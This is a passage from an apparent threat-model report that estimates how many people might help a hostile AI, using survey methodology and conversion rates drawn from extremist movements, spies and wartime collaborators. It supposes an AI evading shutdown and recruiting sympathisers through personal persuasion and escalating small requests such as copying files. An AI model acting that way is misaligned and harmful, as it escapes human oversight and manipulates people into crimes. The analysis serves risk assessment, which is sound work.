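Errors can also make a view look rarer than it is. Respondents who say they would hide a hostile AI are telling a company that may know their names that they are willing to commit a crime, so some real supporters would lie. But when a view is rare, these lies hardly change the result. In the first example, if half of the real supporters concealed their view, the observed share would fall only from 2.10 to 2.05 per cent.

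Westwood and colleagues checked whether respondents were hiding support for violence by using a standard questionnaire that measures how much people want to make a good impression. They found no sign that this desire lowered reported support. But someone with a serious plan to break the law has a different reason to keep quiet, which the questionnaire doesn't measure.

Committed people may also never take the survey. Pew's probability panel is among the better ones, and 86 per cent of the members invited to a June 2026 survey answered it. But Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 3 per cent, which also accounts for people who declined to join the panel or dropped out of it. If committed followers were a third as likely as other people to end up on such a panel, it would contain a third as many of them as it should. Weighting could not correct for this,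 because no census records how many people feel loyal to an AI.

Distrust of polls is one plausible reason for refusing to take part. In Verasight's *Fewer than a third of Americans trust public polling*, a survey of 1,000 adults in May 2026, 33.2 per cent distrusted polls and 11.0 per cent strongly distrusted them. The respondents had joined a survey panel, so distrust is probably higher among people who hadn't. There could also be a bias in the opposite direction, because AI enthusiasts may be happy to answer questions about AI. Panels can differ for unknown reasons too, as the AIMS and Prolific samples did.

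Because false positives inflate a survey result, it can be treated as an upper bound on the number of committed followers, but only with an assumption about how many of them answer honestly. Leaving chance aside, the true share among respondents cannot exceed the observed share divided by the sensitivity, which is the fraction of real supporters who say yes. If 2.1 per cent say yes and at least half of the real supporters admit it, the true share is at most 4.2 per cent. That bound would allow about 11 million US adults, and it does not cover people who refused to take part. Screening out false positives lowers the observed share, but it may also remove real supporters.

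List experiments let researchers study views that people are ashamed to admit. Researchers give half of the respondents a list of, say, four harmless statements and ask how many apply to them, without asking which. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I would help an AI escape a court-ordered shutdown." If the first group's average is 2.00 and the second's is 2.10, about 10 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can't tell whether a particular person agrees with it unless all five statements apply to that person or none does.

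This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If answers typically vary by about one statement from person to person, two groups of 1,000 give a margin of error of nearly nine percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take more than seven million people in each group. Careless answers also inflate the estimate. Someone who picks a number at random averages 2.0 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, so if 1% of respondents do this, they add about half a percentage point to the estimated support for the AI. List experiments can show that a fairly common view is more common than people admit, but they can't detect support as rare as one person in a thousand, and they don't reach anyone who refuses the survey.

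### Surveys that machines answer

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that used a language model to complete online surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, and its answers never included an impossible claim, such as having visited the moon. Trap questions like Mercer's would therefore not have caught it, and removing careless humans could raise the proportion of machines in the sample.

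Westwood also calculated that in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. Even fewer could distort the estimate for a rare view. Two fake supporters in a sample of 1,600 would add more than 0.1 percentage points, as much as all the real supporters in the first example. Campaigners for AI rights might want support for AI to look higher, and so might people who want to alarm the public about it.

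Without any such instruction, a program answering the survey would probably lower the observed share. Westwood's program never endorsed two statements on a questionnaire about the desire for chaos, and he thinks the model's safety training was likely part of the reason. A similar program would probably say no if asked whether it would help a hostile AI. That answer would reflect the model's training, but the survey would record it as a human respondent's opinion.

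Human respondents can also submit a machine's opinion as their own. Westwood cites a 2024 finding that 34.3 per cent of respondents in a Prolific sample used AI to help answer open-ended questions. Some respondents in the Orion survey might likewise have a chatbot write their reasons for hiding the AI.

Researchers disagree about how often machines complete real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that monitors its members' devices and past answers. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code, which prevents others from checking the result. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their main point is still fair, because Westwood showed what a program could do but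 did not measure how many are doing it.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that looked for machine-written text in survey responses. It found probable cases in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but in about 16 per cent of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. A rate just under 1 per cent would be harmless in most polls, but if only 0.1 per cent of people hold a view, machine-written responses supporting it could outnumber those from real supporters several times over.

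Many apparent bots have also turned out to be people. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Litman's team showed pictures of objects such as an aubergine to online platform workers with a record of poor answers. Ninety-six per cent used the Indian English names rather than the American ones, and the team interviewed some of the workers by video to confirm they were human.

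Both kinds of fraud are much harder to commit on a panel that recruits people by post from randomly chosen addresses. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* gives the example of a cheat with five AI accounts, each completing 200 opt-in surveys a day for a dollar apiece, who earns $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account and could earn about $22. A probability sample is therefore the best choice for a survey about siding with AI, although one with a response rate of 3 per cent could still miss most of the people it was meant to count.

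## How many sympathisers of fringe causes take action

Polls can roughly measure how many people sympathise with a cause, but not how many would break the law for it. Police and court records give a rough count of those who do. Dividing that count by the number of sympathisers gives the conversion rate. Nobody has such records for AI yet, so this section uses rates from other causes. In the cases below, the rate ranges from about one in four million to one in fifty, and much of that range depends on who counts as a sympathiser.

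### Opinion and action

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers and security officials tried to work out how people become terrorists. Many of the early theories described a staircase or a series of stages in which extreme beliefs lead to violence. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) object that these theories explain little about the step from belief to violence. Their model separates the two into a pyramid of opinion and a pyramid of action.

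The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about the cause at its base, followed by people who believe in it but don't justify violence, people who do justify violence, and, at the top, people who feel a personal duty to commit it. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing for the cause, through lawful activists and lawbreakers, to those who attack civilians. People can skip levels, and someone near the top of the opinion pyramid may never act.

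Polls and arrests give a rough idea of how many sympathisers act. McCauley and Moskalenko report that at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain thought suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, while perhaps hundreds took part in jihadist violence. They conclude that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act, a round figure that corresponds to 500 people out of 50,000 acting. But more than half of the same population believed that the war on terrorism was a war on Islam, and 500 would be less than 0.1 per cent of that group. A conversion rate therefore means little unless it is clear which opinion defines a sympathiser.

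Many people also act without first holding the opinion. Some join a violent group to follow a friend or a lover, take revenge, gain status or escape their own problems, and pick up the ideology later, if at all. A count of everyone who acted includes these people, so it overstates the number of committed followers, which is the number that matters here.

Lawful activism doesn't seem to be a reliable step towards violence either. McCauley and Moskalenko summarise a comparison of 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 radicals from the same countries who had never been violent. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have taken part in political protest, studied at university and held a job. The groups are small, but the comparison gives no reason to treat campaigners for AI rights as future followers of a hostile AI.

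People who endorse destruction in general are especially unlikely to act on it. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux study what they call the "need for chaos", a wish to tear down the social order, which they link to frustrated ambition for status. In results they circulated in 2018, about 24 per cent of Americans agreed that society should be burned to the ground. That would be around 60 million adults, and almost none of them have tried it. Some were surely answering carelessly, and others may have meant only that they despise politicians. The researchers set out to explain a much milder behaviour, sharing hostile political rumours online, and found that people with a high need for chaos were more willing to do it.

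The 24 per cent is therefore useless as an estimate of how many people would help an AI out of hatred for humankind.

### Animal advocacy

Animal advocates are the closest comparison, since they take the side of beings that aren't human and a few of them break the law to do so. Sympathy for their cause is common. In a May 2015 Gallup poll, 32 per cent of Americans said that animals should have the same rights as people, and another 62 per cent said that animals deserved some protection but that humans could still use them (Riffkin, 2015, *In U.S., More Say Animals Should Have Same Rights as People*). Gallup telephoned people at random but asked only 497 of them this question, so the margin of error was five points.

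Taken literally, 32 per cent is about 79 million adults who would give animals the same rights as people. Most of them eat meat. Gallup's *In U.S., 4% Identify as Vegetarian, 1% as Vegan* reports a poll from July 2023, and Gallup found similar shares in 2012 and 2018. Even if every vegetarian and vegan wanted equal rights for animals, about five in six supporters would be neither. Some self-described vegetarians also eat meat. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* cites an estimate that about 1 per cent of Americans both call themselves vegetarian and report eating no meat. In the main AIMS sample of late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues recorded 0.5 per cent as vegan, which is five or six people out of 1,099.

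*Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis 2017) reports that 47.4 per cent of US adults with an opinion supported a ban on slaughterhouses. The Sentience Institute, which ran the survey, had predicted between 15 and 42 per cent. But 97.5 per cent also agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to choose. Since only 2.5 per cent did not agree, nearly everyone who backed the ban also rejected the principle behind it, unless very different people skipped the two questions.

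In the same survey, 41.2 per cent said they would probably join a demonstration against factory farming if it was nearby, suited their schedule and a friend invited them. That is about 100 million people. If one in a hundred of them had meant it, animal advocates could have assembled a million demonstrators, but they have never come close to that number. There is no reason to think that the institute's similar AIMS question, about demonstrating for sentient AIs, predicts turnout any better.

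To find out what people meant by supporting the slaughterhouse ban, Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray repeated the question and then asked supporters whether they had known that they could not eat meat without slaughterhouses. According to Rethink Priorities, 27.1 per cent of supporters said they hadn't. Excluding them cut support from 47 to 34 per cent, and others may have been too embarrassed to admit it.

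Rethink Priorities then ran its own surveys in 2022, showing people a short argument on each side before they answered. Support was 20.4 per cent in a group of 350 people, and 7.9 per cent in another 350 who also had to explain their answer. A larger survey of 2,698 people, all of whom had to explain, gave 15.7 per cent. Asking for an explanation may have lowered support, but the first two results were imprecise, and the gap between them shrank to five points without the weighting. All three results are still far below 47 per cent.

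The Sentience Institute's 2020 and 2021 surveys gave similarly high figures, 44.8 and 49.1 per cent. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026) lists six waves with 7,165 participants in all. As Rethink Priorities points out, repeating a question can show that people will give the same answer again, but not what they meant by it. The same would be true of a stable result on AI rights.

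In November 2024, Denver voters rejected a measure that would have closed the city's only working slaughterhouse, a lamb-packing plant with 160 jobs, by January 2026 and banned new ones. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that about 65 per cent voted against it. Denver7's *Denver's only slaughterhouse survives as voters reject Initiated Ordinance 309* gave an unofficial count of more than 307,000 ballots, with 35.74 per cent, or about 110,000, in favour.

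That is well above the support Rethink Priorities found for a national ban, but the two proposals were very different. Denver's shops would have gone on selling meat from elsewhere, so people could vote for the measure without giving up meat. Many people didn't vote, so only about a fifth of the city's adults voted in favour. People can also vote against slaughterhouses for reasons other than concern for animals. In 2022, 48 per cent of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, supported a ban on new slaughterhouses within the city, and the group behind that proposal said it had no objection to slaughterhouses elsewhere.

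Voting for a fringe cause is legal, secret and quick, but very few sympathisers commit serious crimes for one. The Animal Liberation Front (ALF), founded in 1976, is a loose label for anyone willing to attack businesses that use animals. START (2013), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, counted 239 arsons and bombings in the United States between 1995 and 2010 by people linked to the ALF or its environmental counterpart, the Earth Liberation Front. It attributed 45 per cent, about 108, to the ALF. The attackers usually targeted property rather than people.

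Two federal cases give a first count of sympathisers who took action. OODA Loop, a security news site, reports that the largest US case against animal and environmental extremists ended in August 2007, after a court had sentenced ten members of the two fronts to between three and thirteen years for a series of arsons. SPLC's *Feds Across Country Move to Smash 'Eco-Terrorists'* reports that in March 2006 a jury convicted six members of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, who used its website to incite violence against people connected with an animal-testing company. Gallup's 2008 poll, in which 25 per cent wanted equal rights for animals, implies about 57 million sympathisers at the time, so these 16 people amount to about one in 3.6 million.

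This rate is too low, because smaller prosecutions added to the 16 and police, according to START, often had trouble identifying the attackers. A more generous estimate is 540 attackers, if each of the ALF's 108 attacks involved five people and nobody took part twice. The real number was probably lower, since the ten defendants in the largest case committed many arsons between them. Even 540 people out of 57 million is only about one in 110,000. If the denominator is vegans, whose diet shows some commitment to the cause, the rate rises to about one in 4,300.

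Some of the numbers are also unreliable because, as Carson et al. remark, few researchers had systematically studied attacks by these groups, even though a senior FBI official had called them one of the most serious domestic terrorism threats in 2005. START's count also leaves out vandalism, break-ins and the release of animals, although freeing an animal is closer than arson to rescuing a condemned model. Animal releases are probably more common than arson, but estimating their rate would require counting people who mostly try not to be noticed.

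Sympathy for a cause can also grow without an increase in violence. The share of Americans who wanted equal rights for animals rose from 25 per cent in 2008 to 32 per cent in 2015, though with samples this small part of the rise could be chance. Yet *Examining Extremism*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, judges the threat from violent animal rights extremists to be at a historical low. If more people came to sympathise with AI, the number who would commit crimes for it wouldn't necessarily grow.

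Unlike animals, an AI can ask people for help, which suggests that a larger share of its sympathisers would take action. But animals don't threaten humanity, so an activist can attack a laboratory without betraying their own species. This difference suggests that a smaller share of an AI's sympathisers would act.

### The Capitol on 6 January 2021

About 2,000 people entered the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump broke in to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat. By the time Trump returned to office in January 2025, prosecutors had charged nearly 1,600 people over the attack, including some who had stayed outside the building. He then granted clemency to almost all of them.

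The denominator comes from the Chicago Project on Security and Threats, a University of Chicago research centre directed by the political scientist Robert Pape. Pape estimated from a June 2021 survey that 21 million adults, about 8 per cent, believed both that Joe Biden was an illegitimate president and that force was justified to restore Trump. Two thousand out of 21 million is about one in 10,000.

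The survey took place five months after the attack, so some of those 21 million may have formed their opinion later, and other people may have held it in January but since dropped it. The project's estimates for 2023 ranged from about 12 to 18 million within a few months. Careless answers also inflate survey estimates of support for violence, so the number who sincerely thought force was justified could be much smaller. If it was five million, the rate would be one in 2,500.

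Most of the 21 million were also far from Washington. Police estimated that about 10,000 people came onto the Capitol grounds and that roughly one in five of them went inside. Those who came were more committed than the average sympathiser, but they also had an easier opportunity to act, because they were in a crowd outside a building with broken doors. Pape's team found that about nine in ten of the people arrested had no link to a militia or similar group.

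### Islamic State's recruits from Western Europe

Travelling to Syria to join Islamic State took much more planning than walking into a building, and recruits risked being killed. In 2018, Joana Cook and Gina Vale, researchers at King's College London, estimated that about 5,900 people from Western Europe had joined the group in Syria and Iraq. That figure includes children, who did not choose to go. In January 2015, Peter Neumann, also at King's, estimated the number of Western European fighters in the conflict at nearly 4,000, including those who had joined other Sunni militant groups.

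Polls on sympathy for Islamic State gave very different results. In July 2014 the polling company ICM, working for a Russian state news agency, found that 16 per cent of people in France had a favourable opinion of the group, compared with 7 per cent in Britain and 2 per cent in Germany. The French figure is nearly twice the share of Muslims in the French population. The group had only just become widely known, so many respondents probably did not know what they were being asked about. Sixteen per cent of French adults is about 8 million people, and about 1,900 people left France for Islamic State. If the poll were accurate, about one in 4,200 sympathisers left.

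McCauley and Moskalenko report that 5 per cent of Muslims justified suicide bombing. That figure gives a better denominator, though it comes from Britain and the United States and isn't about Islamic State. Western Europe had about 16 million Muslim adults in 2016, so 5 per cent would be 800,000 sympathisers. With 5,900 recruits, the rate is about one recruit for every 140 sympathisers, and with 4,000 it is one for every 200. This rate differs from the one based on the French poll by a factor of about 30, although both describe the same movement in the same years.

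Islamic State had advantages that most causes lack. It held territory, it offered recruits a home and often a spouse, and for several years they could reach it easily through Turkey. Once Turkey tightened its border and the group began to lose its cities, few people could still go. Sympathy may have fallen more slowly than the number of travellers, which would mean that the share of sympathisers who went fell because the journey had become harder.

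### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world and came to believe that his followers should help bring it about. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo underground trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan when it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. About 1,200 were renunciates, who had given Aum their property, cut off their families and moved into its communes. Five men released the sarin and five others drove them to and from the stations. Prosecutors eventually charged about 190 members with crimes that included producing sarin, earlier murders and much lesser offences.

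The ten men on the attack teams were one in 1,000 of the members and one in 120 of the renunciates. The 190 people charged were about one in 50 of the members. They were also about one in six of the renunciates, assuming that all of them were renunciates, which is roughly right.

These rates are far higher than the others because joining a movement takes more commitment than answering a poll. Life in the communes probably raised them further. McCauley and Moskalenko write that isolation strengthens a group's hold over its members, who have no one else to turn to and no other standards to judge by. Aum's renunciates lived in such isolation for years.

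But the rates don't measure how many members would have been willing to kill. Asahara and his lieutenants chose the attackers and kept the plan secret from almost everyone else. Most members learned of the attack from the news and had no chance to volunteer or refuse. If Asahara had asked a hundred renunciates instead of ten, many might have agreed, and the rate would have been several times higher with the same membership.

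### The rates compared

| Cause and period | People who acted | Sympathisers | Rate | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal advocacy, US, 2006–07 | 16 convicted in two federal cases | 57 million who wanted equal rights for animals | 1 in 3.6 million | OODA Loop, SPLC, Riffkin |
| Animal advocacy, US, 1995–2010 | At most about 540 in arsons and bombings (assumes five per attack) | The same 57 million | 1 in 110,000 | START, Riffkin |
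| Animal advocacy, US, 1995–2010 | The same 540 | 2.3 million vegans | 1 in 4,300 | START, Gallup |
| Restoring Trump, January 2021 | About 2,000 who entered the Capitol | 21 million who thought force justified | 1 in 10,000 | Chicago Project on Security and Threats |
| Islamic State, Western Europe, to 2018 | About 5,900 who joined | 800,000 who justified suicide bombing | 1 in 140 | Cook and Vale, McCauley and Moskalenko |
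| Aum Shinrikyo, underground attack, 1995 | 10 on the attack teams | 10,000 members | 1 in 1,000 | Japanese court cases |
| Aum Shinrikyo, all crimes, to 1995 | About 190 charged | 10,000 members | 1 in 50 | Japanese court cases |

The rate of serious crime among sympathisers mostly rises with their prior commitment to the cause. Among people who had only told a pollster that they agreed with a broad principle, one in 100,000 or fewer committed a serious crime. Among those who had changed their diet, justified killing or joined a movement, the rate was between about one in 10,000 and one in 50.

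Each of these rates should therefore be applied only to the kind of sympathiser it was measured on. The 45 million or so Americans who say that AI is already sentient are like the people who told Gallup that animals deserve equal rights. Multiplying that number by Aum's one in 50 would give 900,000 followers, which is absurd because most of those people have done nothing about their belief. Matching the groups also reduces the survey error. Vague questions count too many sympathisers in both cases, which makes the conversion rate from the animal survey too low and the number of AI sympathisers too high, so the errors partly cancel out when the two are multiplied.

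### Why the rates may be wrong

Most of these causes are famous because some of their supporters did something terrible, so their rates are higher than those of a typical cause. Suppose there are 100 fringe causes with a million sympathisers each. Five of them produce 100 violent offenders each, and the other 95 produce none. A researcher who studies only the five that made the news will find a rate of one in 10,000, but the rate across all 100 causes is one in 200,000.

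This selection bias is hard to correct, because nobody keeps a list of causes that never grew. It affects Aum most, since few people outside Japan would have heard of the group without the attack. It affects animal advocacy less, because that cause resembles the AI case and would be worth studying even if nobody had committed arson. The bias also matters less when estimating how bad things could get. The causes that grew are the right ones to study for that purpose, provided the answer is treated as a bad case, not a forecast.

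Undetected offenders push the rates the other way. For animal advocacy, the numerator could be off by a factor of more than 30, since 16 convictions and 540 attackers are both defensible figures. The Capitol figure is much more reliable because the building was full of cameras and many intruders filmed themselves. A count of people who helped an AI by keeping a file would be closer to the animal case, or worse, because a hidden copy, unlike arson, leaves no visible damage.

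The periods differ as well. The 540 animal activists are spread over 16 years, so about 34 a year would have acted on average, or one sympathiser in 1.7 million. The crowd at the Capitol acted in one afternoon. A conflict with an AI might last days or years, and a rate based on 16 years of activity could greatly overstate how many people would help the AI in the first week. But a sudden crisis could bring out many people at once, as happened in Washington.

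Opportunity and leadership may matter more than any of this. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people with radical opinions act on them. Their example is Humam al-Balawi, who wrote violent jihadist posts online for months but did nothing else until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan. A researcher calculating the rate of action before he went to Pakistan would have counted him among those who only talk.

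### Whether an AI could raise the rate

Animal advocates, Trump's supporters and Islamic State all reached most of their sympathisers through speeches, videos and posts addressed to everyone. An AI could talk to each sympathiser separately, answer their particular doubts at any hour and offer them something specific to do. Persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it would be good at answering doubts, although most of the effect they measured faded within months.

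In a simple model, the conversion rate is the share of sympathisers who would act given the chance, multiplied by the share of those willing people who get the chance. If one sympathiser in 1,000 is willing and one in 100 of the willing gets a chance, the rate is one in 100,000. An AI that gave all of the willing a chance would raise the rate to one in 1,000, but could raise it further only by changing people's minds. The Capitol offers some support for the model, since the rate was much higher among people already on the grounds than among sympathisers in general. But nobody has measured the two factors separately for any of these causes, so the size of the increase is a guess.

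An AI could also begin with small requests. The psychologist John Horgan, whose work McCauley and Moskalenko review, found that people usually move towards terrorism gradually, from lawful activism to minor errands and then to violence. A person who would refuse to sabotage a power station might agree to a task that seems harmless, and each step makes the next feel less strange.

The main objection is that people rarely join a dangerous cause because a stranger persuaded them. Marc Sageman studied 172 people who took part in jihad against the West and found that family and friendship were central to their involvement. Some adopted the ideology only after joining. Mohammed Hafez found that the great majority of foreign fighters in Iraq had travelled there in small groups. Friends can vouch for each other, and someone whose friends are going may be ashamed to stay behind. McCauley and Moskalenko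 (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, also stress group dynamics, and add that what people believe the wider public thinks can encourage or discourage violence.

People who helped an AI that had turned on humans would have no comrades to impress unless they found each other, and nearly everyone they knew would despise what they were doing. A sympathiser who got a message from a fugitive AI would have good reason to suspect that it came from a prankster or a police officer.

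But the evidence on friendship comes mainly from people who joined groups, so it doesn't rule out people acting alone. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a rare kind of lone attacker who is mentally healthy and has friends and family, but feels unusually strong sympathy for victims of injustice. Their example is Clayton Waagner, who shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. He decided to act while holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter. Someone who believed that engineers were about to kill a conscious being might feel similar sympathy without belonging to a group.

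McCauley and Moskalenko also list helping a friend or loved one among the reasons people join a violent cause. In every case they studied, that friend or loved one was human. If a person can feel the same loyalty to a chatbot, the AI would itself be the personal tie, and the objection would be much weaker.

On present evidence the objection is convincing for serious crimes, where recruits have usually needed other people to encourage them and share the risk. It is much less convincing for small acts that a person can do alone at home, such as copying a file. Copying a file takes very little courage, so the share of sympathisers who would do it could be far higher than the share who would commit arson.

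## How often people have sided with an enemy power

A committed follower of a hostile AI would have to betray their own side, which activists in fringe movements rarely do. Spies and wartime collaborators are a closer comparison, because many of them knowingly help a power their community regards as an enemy. Collaboration has been thousands of times more common than spying. Collaborators under occupation join a power whose soldiers are already present, while peacetime spies usually help a distant power that cannot protect them at home.

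### Americans who spied

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Most were convicted, but some defected, killed themselves before trial or received immunity. About one in nine did something other than pass secrets to a foreign government, such as leaking to the press or breaking export laws.

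We can estimate a rough rate by comparing this count with the number of people trusted with secrets. Of the 209 offenders, 62 had no security clearance when they began, which leaves 147 who did. About 4.2 million people held clearances in 2015, down from 5.1 million in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. Nobody made a full count before 2010, but the same organisation's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* cites an official estimate of 3.2 million for 1993. If an average of four million people held clearances over the 69 years, the total is 276 million person-years, or about 1.9 million for each known offender with a clearance. At that rate, about one clearance holder in 190,000 would start spying within ten years and later be exposed.

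Most of them did not act from conviction. Herbig and earlier coders gave each of the 209 one main motive: money for 102, divided loyalties for 52, a grievance (usually about work) for 27, a wish to please someone for 19, and coercion, thrills or a desire for recognition for the other nine. These counts are rough, because the coders relied on published accounts and caught spies tend to describe their motives in a flattering way.

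Divided loyalties means putting another country or cause before the United States. It includes belief in communism and support for terrorist groups, but also attachment to a foreign country. An AI has no home country where people could have relatives, so only some of the 52 offenders with divided loyalties are comparable to people who would side with an AI. Twenty of the 52 had no other motive. Herbig reports that 24 offenders acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment, which is good evidence that they believed in what they were doing.

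Gwendolyn and Kendall Myers nearly fit the definition of a committed follower. Disillusioned with American politics, they spied for Cuba for 30 years. Kendall memorised documents or took notes at the State Department, and Gwendolyn transcribed them at home. When an FBI agent posing as a Cuban offered them more work, Kendall said he had been thinking "it would be fun to get back in to it".

Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, would not count as knowingly siding with an enemy power, because he believed the man paying him was sending his information to Taiwan, when it was really going to China. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor, gave secrets to his lover, a 27-year-old Chinese student. His lawyer said he had acted out of love and had not meant to harm the United States. Attachment can evidently lead someone to help a foreign power without believing in its cause.

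A quarter of the whole group acted from divided loyalties. If the same share of the 147 clearance holders did, that would be about 37 people, or one in every 750,000 clearance holders over ten years. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would have about a 1 in 150 chance of one of them becoming such a spy within a decade.

The true rate is almost certainly higher, since some spies are never caught. If there were nine undetected spies for each known one, the company's chance would be about 1 in 15. Counting only people with access to secrets would also raise the rate by nearly half, since only 2.9 million of the 4.2 million people eligible for access in 2019 had it, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021). Vetting may also lower the rate, because some of the people turned away might have been more likely to spy. In 2012 the CIA refused 4.9 per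 cent of the clearance applications it reviewed.

### Joining an occupier

Germany invaded Norway and the Netherlands in the spring of 1940. Both countries already had a fascist party, Vidkun Quisling's Nasjonal Samling (NS) in Norway and the NSB in the Netherlands. In September 1940 the Germans banned every other party in Norway and gave NS most of the posts in a new government. According to DigitaltMuseum, an online archive of Norwegian museums, NS probably had only a few hundred members in April 1940, and its membership peaked at 43,400 adults in November 1943.

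That peak was about 1.5 per cent of Norway's 2.9 million people. Members came and went, and Statistics Norway's *Statistikk over landssvik 1940-1945* (1954) estimates that more than 60,000 people, or about 2 per cent of the population, belonged to the party at some point.

The NSB peaked at over 75,000 members in 1941, according to *Dutch National Socialist Party (NSB) (in numbers)* by NIOD, the Dutch institute for war studies. The Netherlands had about nine million people, so about 0.8 per cent of the population belonged to the party. Before the war, close to 4 per cent of Dutch voters had backed it.

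Far fewer Norwegians fought for Germany. By May 1944 about 9,000 Norwegians, roughly one in 320, had applied for German war service, and the Germans had accepted about 5,000. Most of those who served joined the Waffen-SS, and 3,600 Norwegians fought at the front, according to the Czech Academy of Sciences' *On Norwegian Soil*.

After the Second World War, Norway investigated nearly 93,000 cases of suspected collaboration. *The Last Word*, a history of the trials, calls this the most extensive reckoning with collaborators in Europe. Courts and prosecutors punished 46,085 people, or 1.6 per cent of the population. Of these, 17,802 had broken the treason sections of the criminal code or a clause on active collaboration, which covered informers and people who had fought for Germany. Another 21,897 were punished for belonging to Nasjonal Samling, Norway's fascist party, and most of the rest had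 supported the party or profited from the occupation.

### Believers and opportunists

It is much harder to say how many of these people believed in the cause. Court convictions are little help, because Norway made party membership itself an offence and prosecuted active and passive members alike. *The Last Word* notes that critics objected to convicting people without proof of intent. The legal categories don't separate committed members from passive ones either. When officials checked a sample of people given longer sentences for membership alone, they found that many had spread propaganda, stood guard or taken part in raids.

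No one had made a large study of collaborators' motives by 1954, according to Statistisk Sentralbyrå. It cites the law professor Johannes Andenæs, who thought people's social surroundings often strongly influenced whether they joined. DigitaltMuseum says some of the new members expected Germany to win.

The few hundred people who belonged to NS in April 1940 had joined when the party had no jobs or protection to offer, so most were probably believers. If they numbered 300, they were about one Norwegian in 10,000. But they had joined a Norwegian party rather than an occupying power, and some may have been appalled by the invasion.

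The 9,000 who applied to fight for Germany were willing to risk their lives, which suggests conviction, but some may have wanted pay or adventure. Many were very young, and 64 per cent of the 676 Norwegians who died in German service were under 25. The SS also presented the war as a campaign against the Soviet Union, so a volunteer could believe he was defending Norway. Courts at first gave these men between four and ten years in prison. Later they gave adults three or four years and the young much less, partly because the courts had come to see the volunteers' motives differently.

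A reasonable guess is that between one in 10,000 and one in a few hundred Norwegians helped the occupiers out of conviction. Most of the others on the membership rolls probably joined for other reasons, such as their career, a relative or a wish to avoid trouble.

### Membership and the fortunes of war

The table shows how membership of the two parties changed during the war, using figures from Statistisk Sentralbyrå, NIOD and, for April 1940, DigitaltMuseum.

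| Date | NS, Norway | NSB, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| April 1940 | a few hundred | |
| June 1940 | | about 27,000 |
| October 1940 | 6,943 | |
| January 1941 | 23,797 | |
| July to September 1941 | | over 75,000 |
| January 1942 | 34,434 | |
| January 1943 | 41,183 | |
| Around the end of 1943 | 43,289 | over 63,000 |
| July 1944 | | about 74,000 |
| October 1944 | 42,444 | |

Both parties grew fastest while Germany was winning. NS membership more than tripled between October 1940 and January 1941, just after NS became the only legal party. Germany controlled Norway in those months and also looked likely to win the war, so we can't tell from the figures whether its control or its expected victory attracted new members.

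From 1943 we can separate the two reasons, because Germany lost the battle of Stalingrad that winter and was retreating for most of the rest of the war, but still controlled both countries. If people had belonged to these parties only because they expected Germany to win, membership should have collapsed. In Norway it rose slightly during 1943 and was only 2 per cent lower by October 1944. The NSB had lost about a sixth of its members since 1941, but it gained some 11,000 in the first half of 1944.

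Members who stayed may have had little to gain by leaving. Norway's government in exile had made membership a crime in January 1942, so someone who left in 1944 would still have been guilty of having belonged. This explains the new Dutch members less well, but some of them may have wanted a job or protection from a party that could still provide both.

The NSB began to fall apart after the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944. On 5 September a rumour spread that the liberation of the Netherlands was only hours away, and about 65,000 people from collaborators' families fled to Germany. Some may still have believed in the cause and feared revenge. But the timing suggests people responded faster to the loss of German control where they lived than to defeats at the front.

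### Hunted or winning

Support can be much higher for a movement that rules its own country. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources, estimates that about 11 per cent of Germans belonged to the Nazi Party when it was largest, although the party restricted new membership for several years. The next table compares that figure with the others.

| Group | People | Rate | Sources |
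|---|---|---|---|
| US clearance holders who spied from divided loyalties | about 37 known, 1947–2015 | 1 in 750,000 over ten years | Herbig, Federation of American Scientists |
| Norwegians who applied for German war service | about 9,000 | 1 in 320 | Statistisk Sentralbyrå |
| Norwegians punished for treason or active collaboration | 17,802 | 1 in 160 | Statistisk Sentralbyrå |
| NSB members, 1941 | over 75,000 | 1 in 120 | NIOD |
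| NS adult members, November 1943 | 43,400 | 1 in 67 | DigitaltMuseum |
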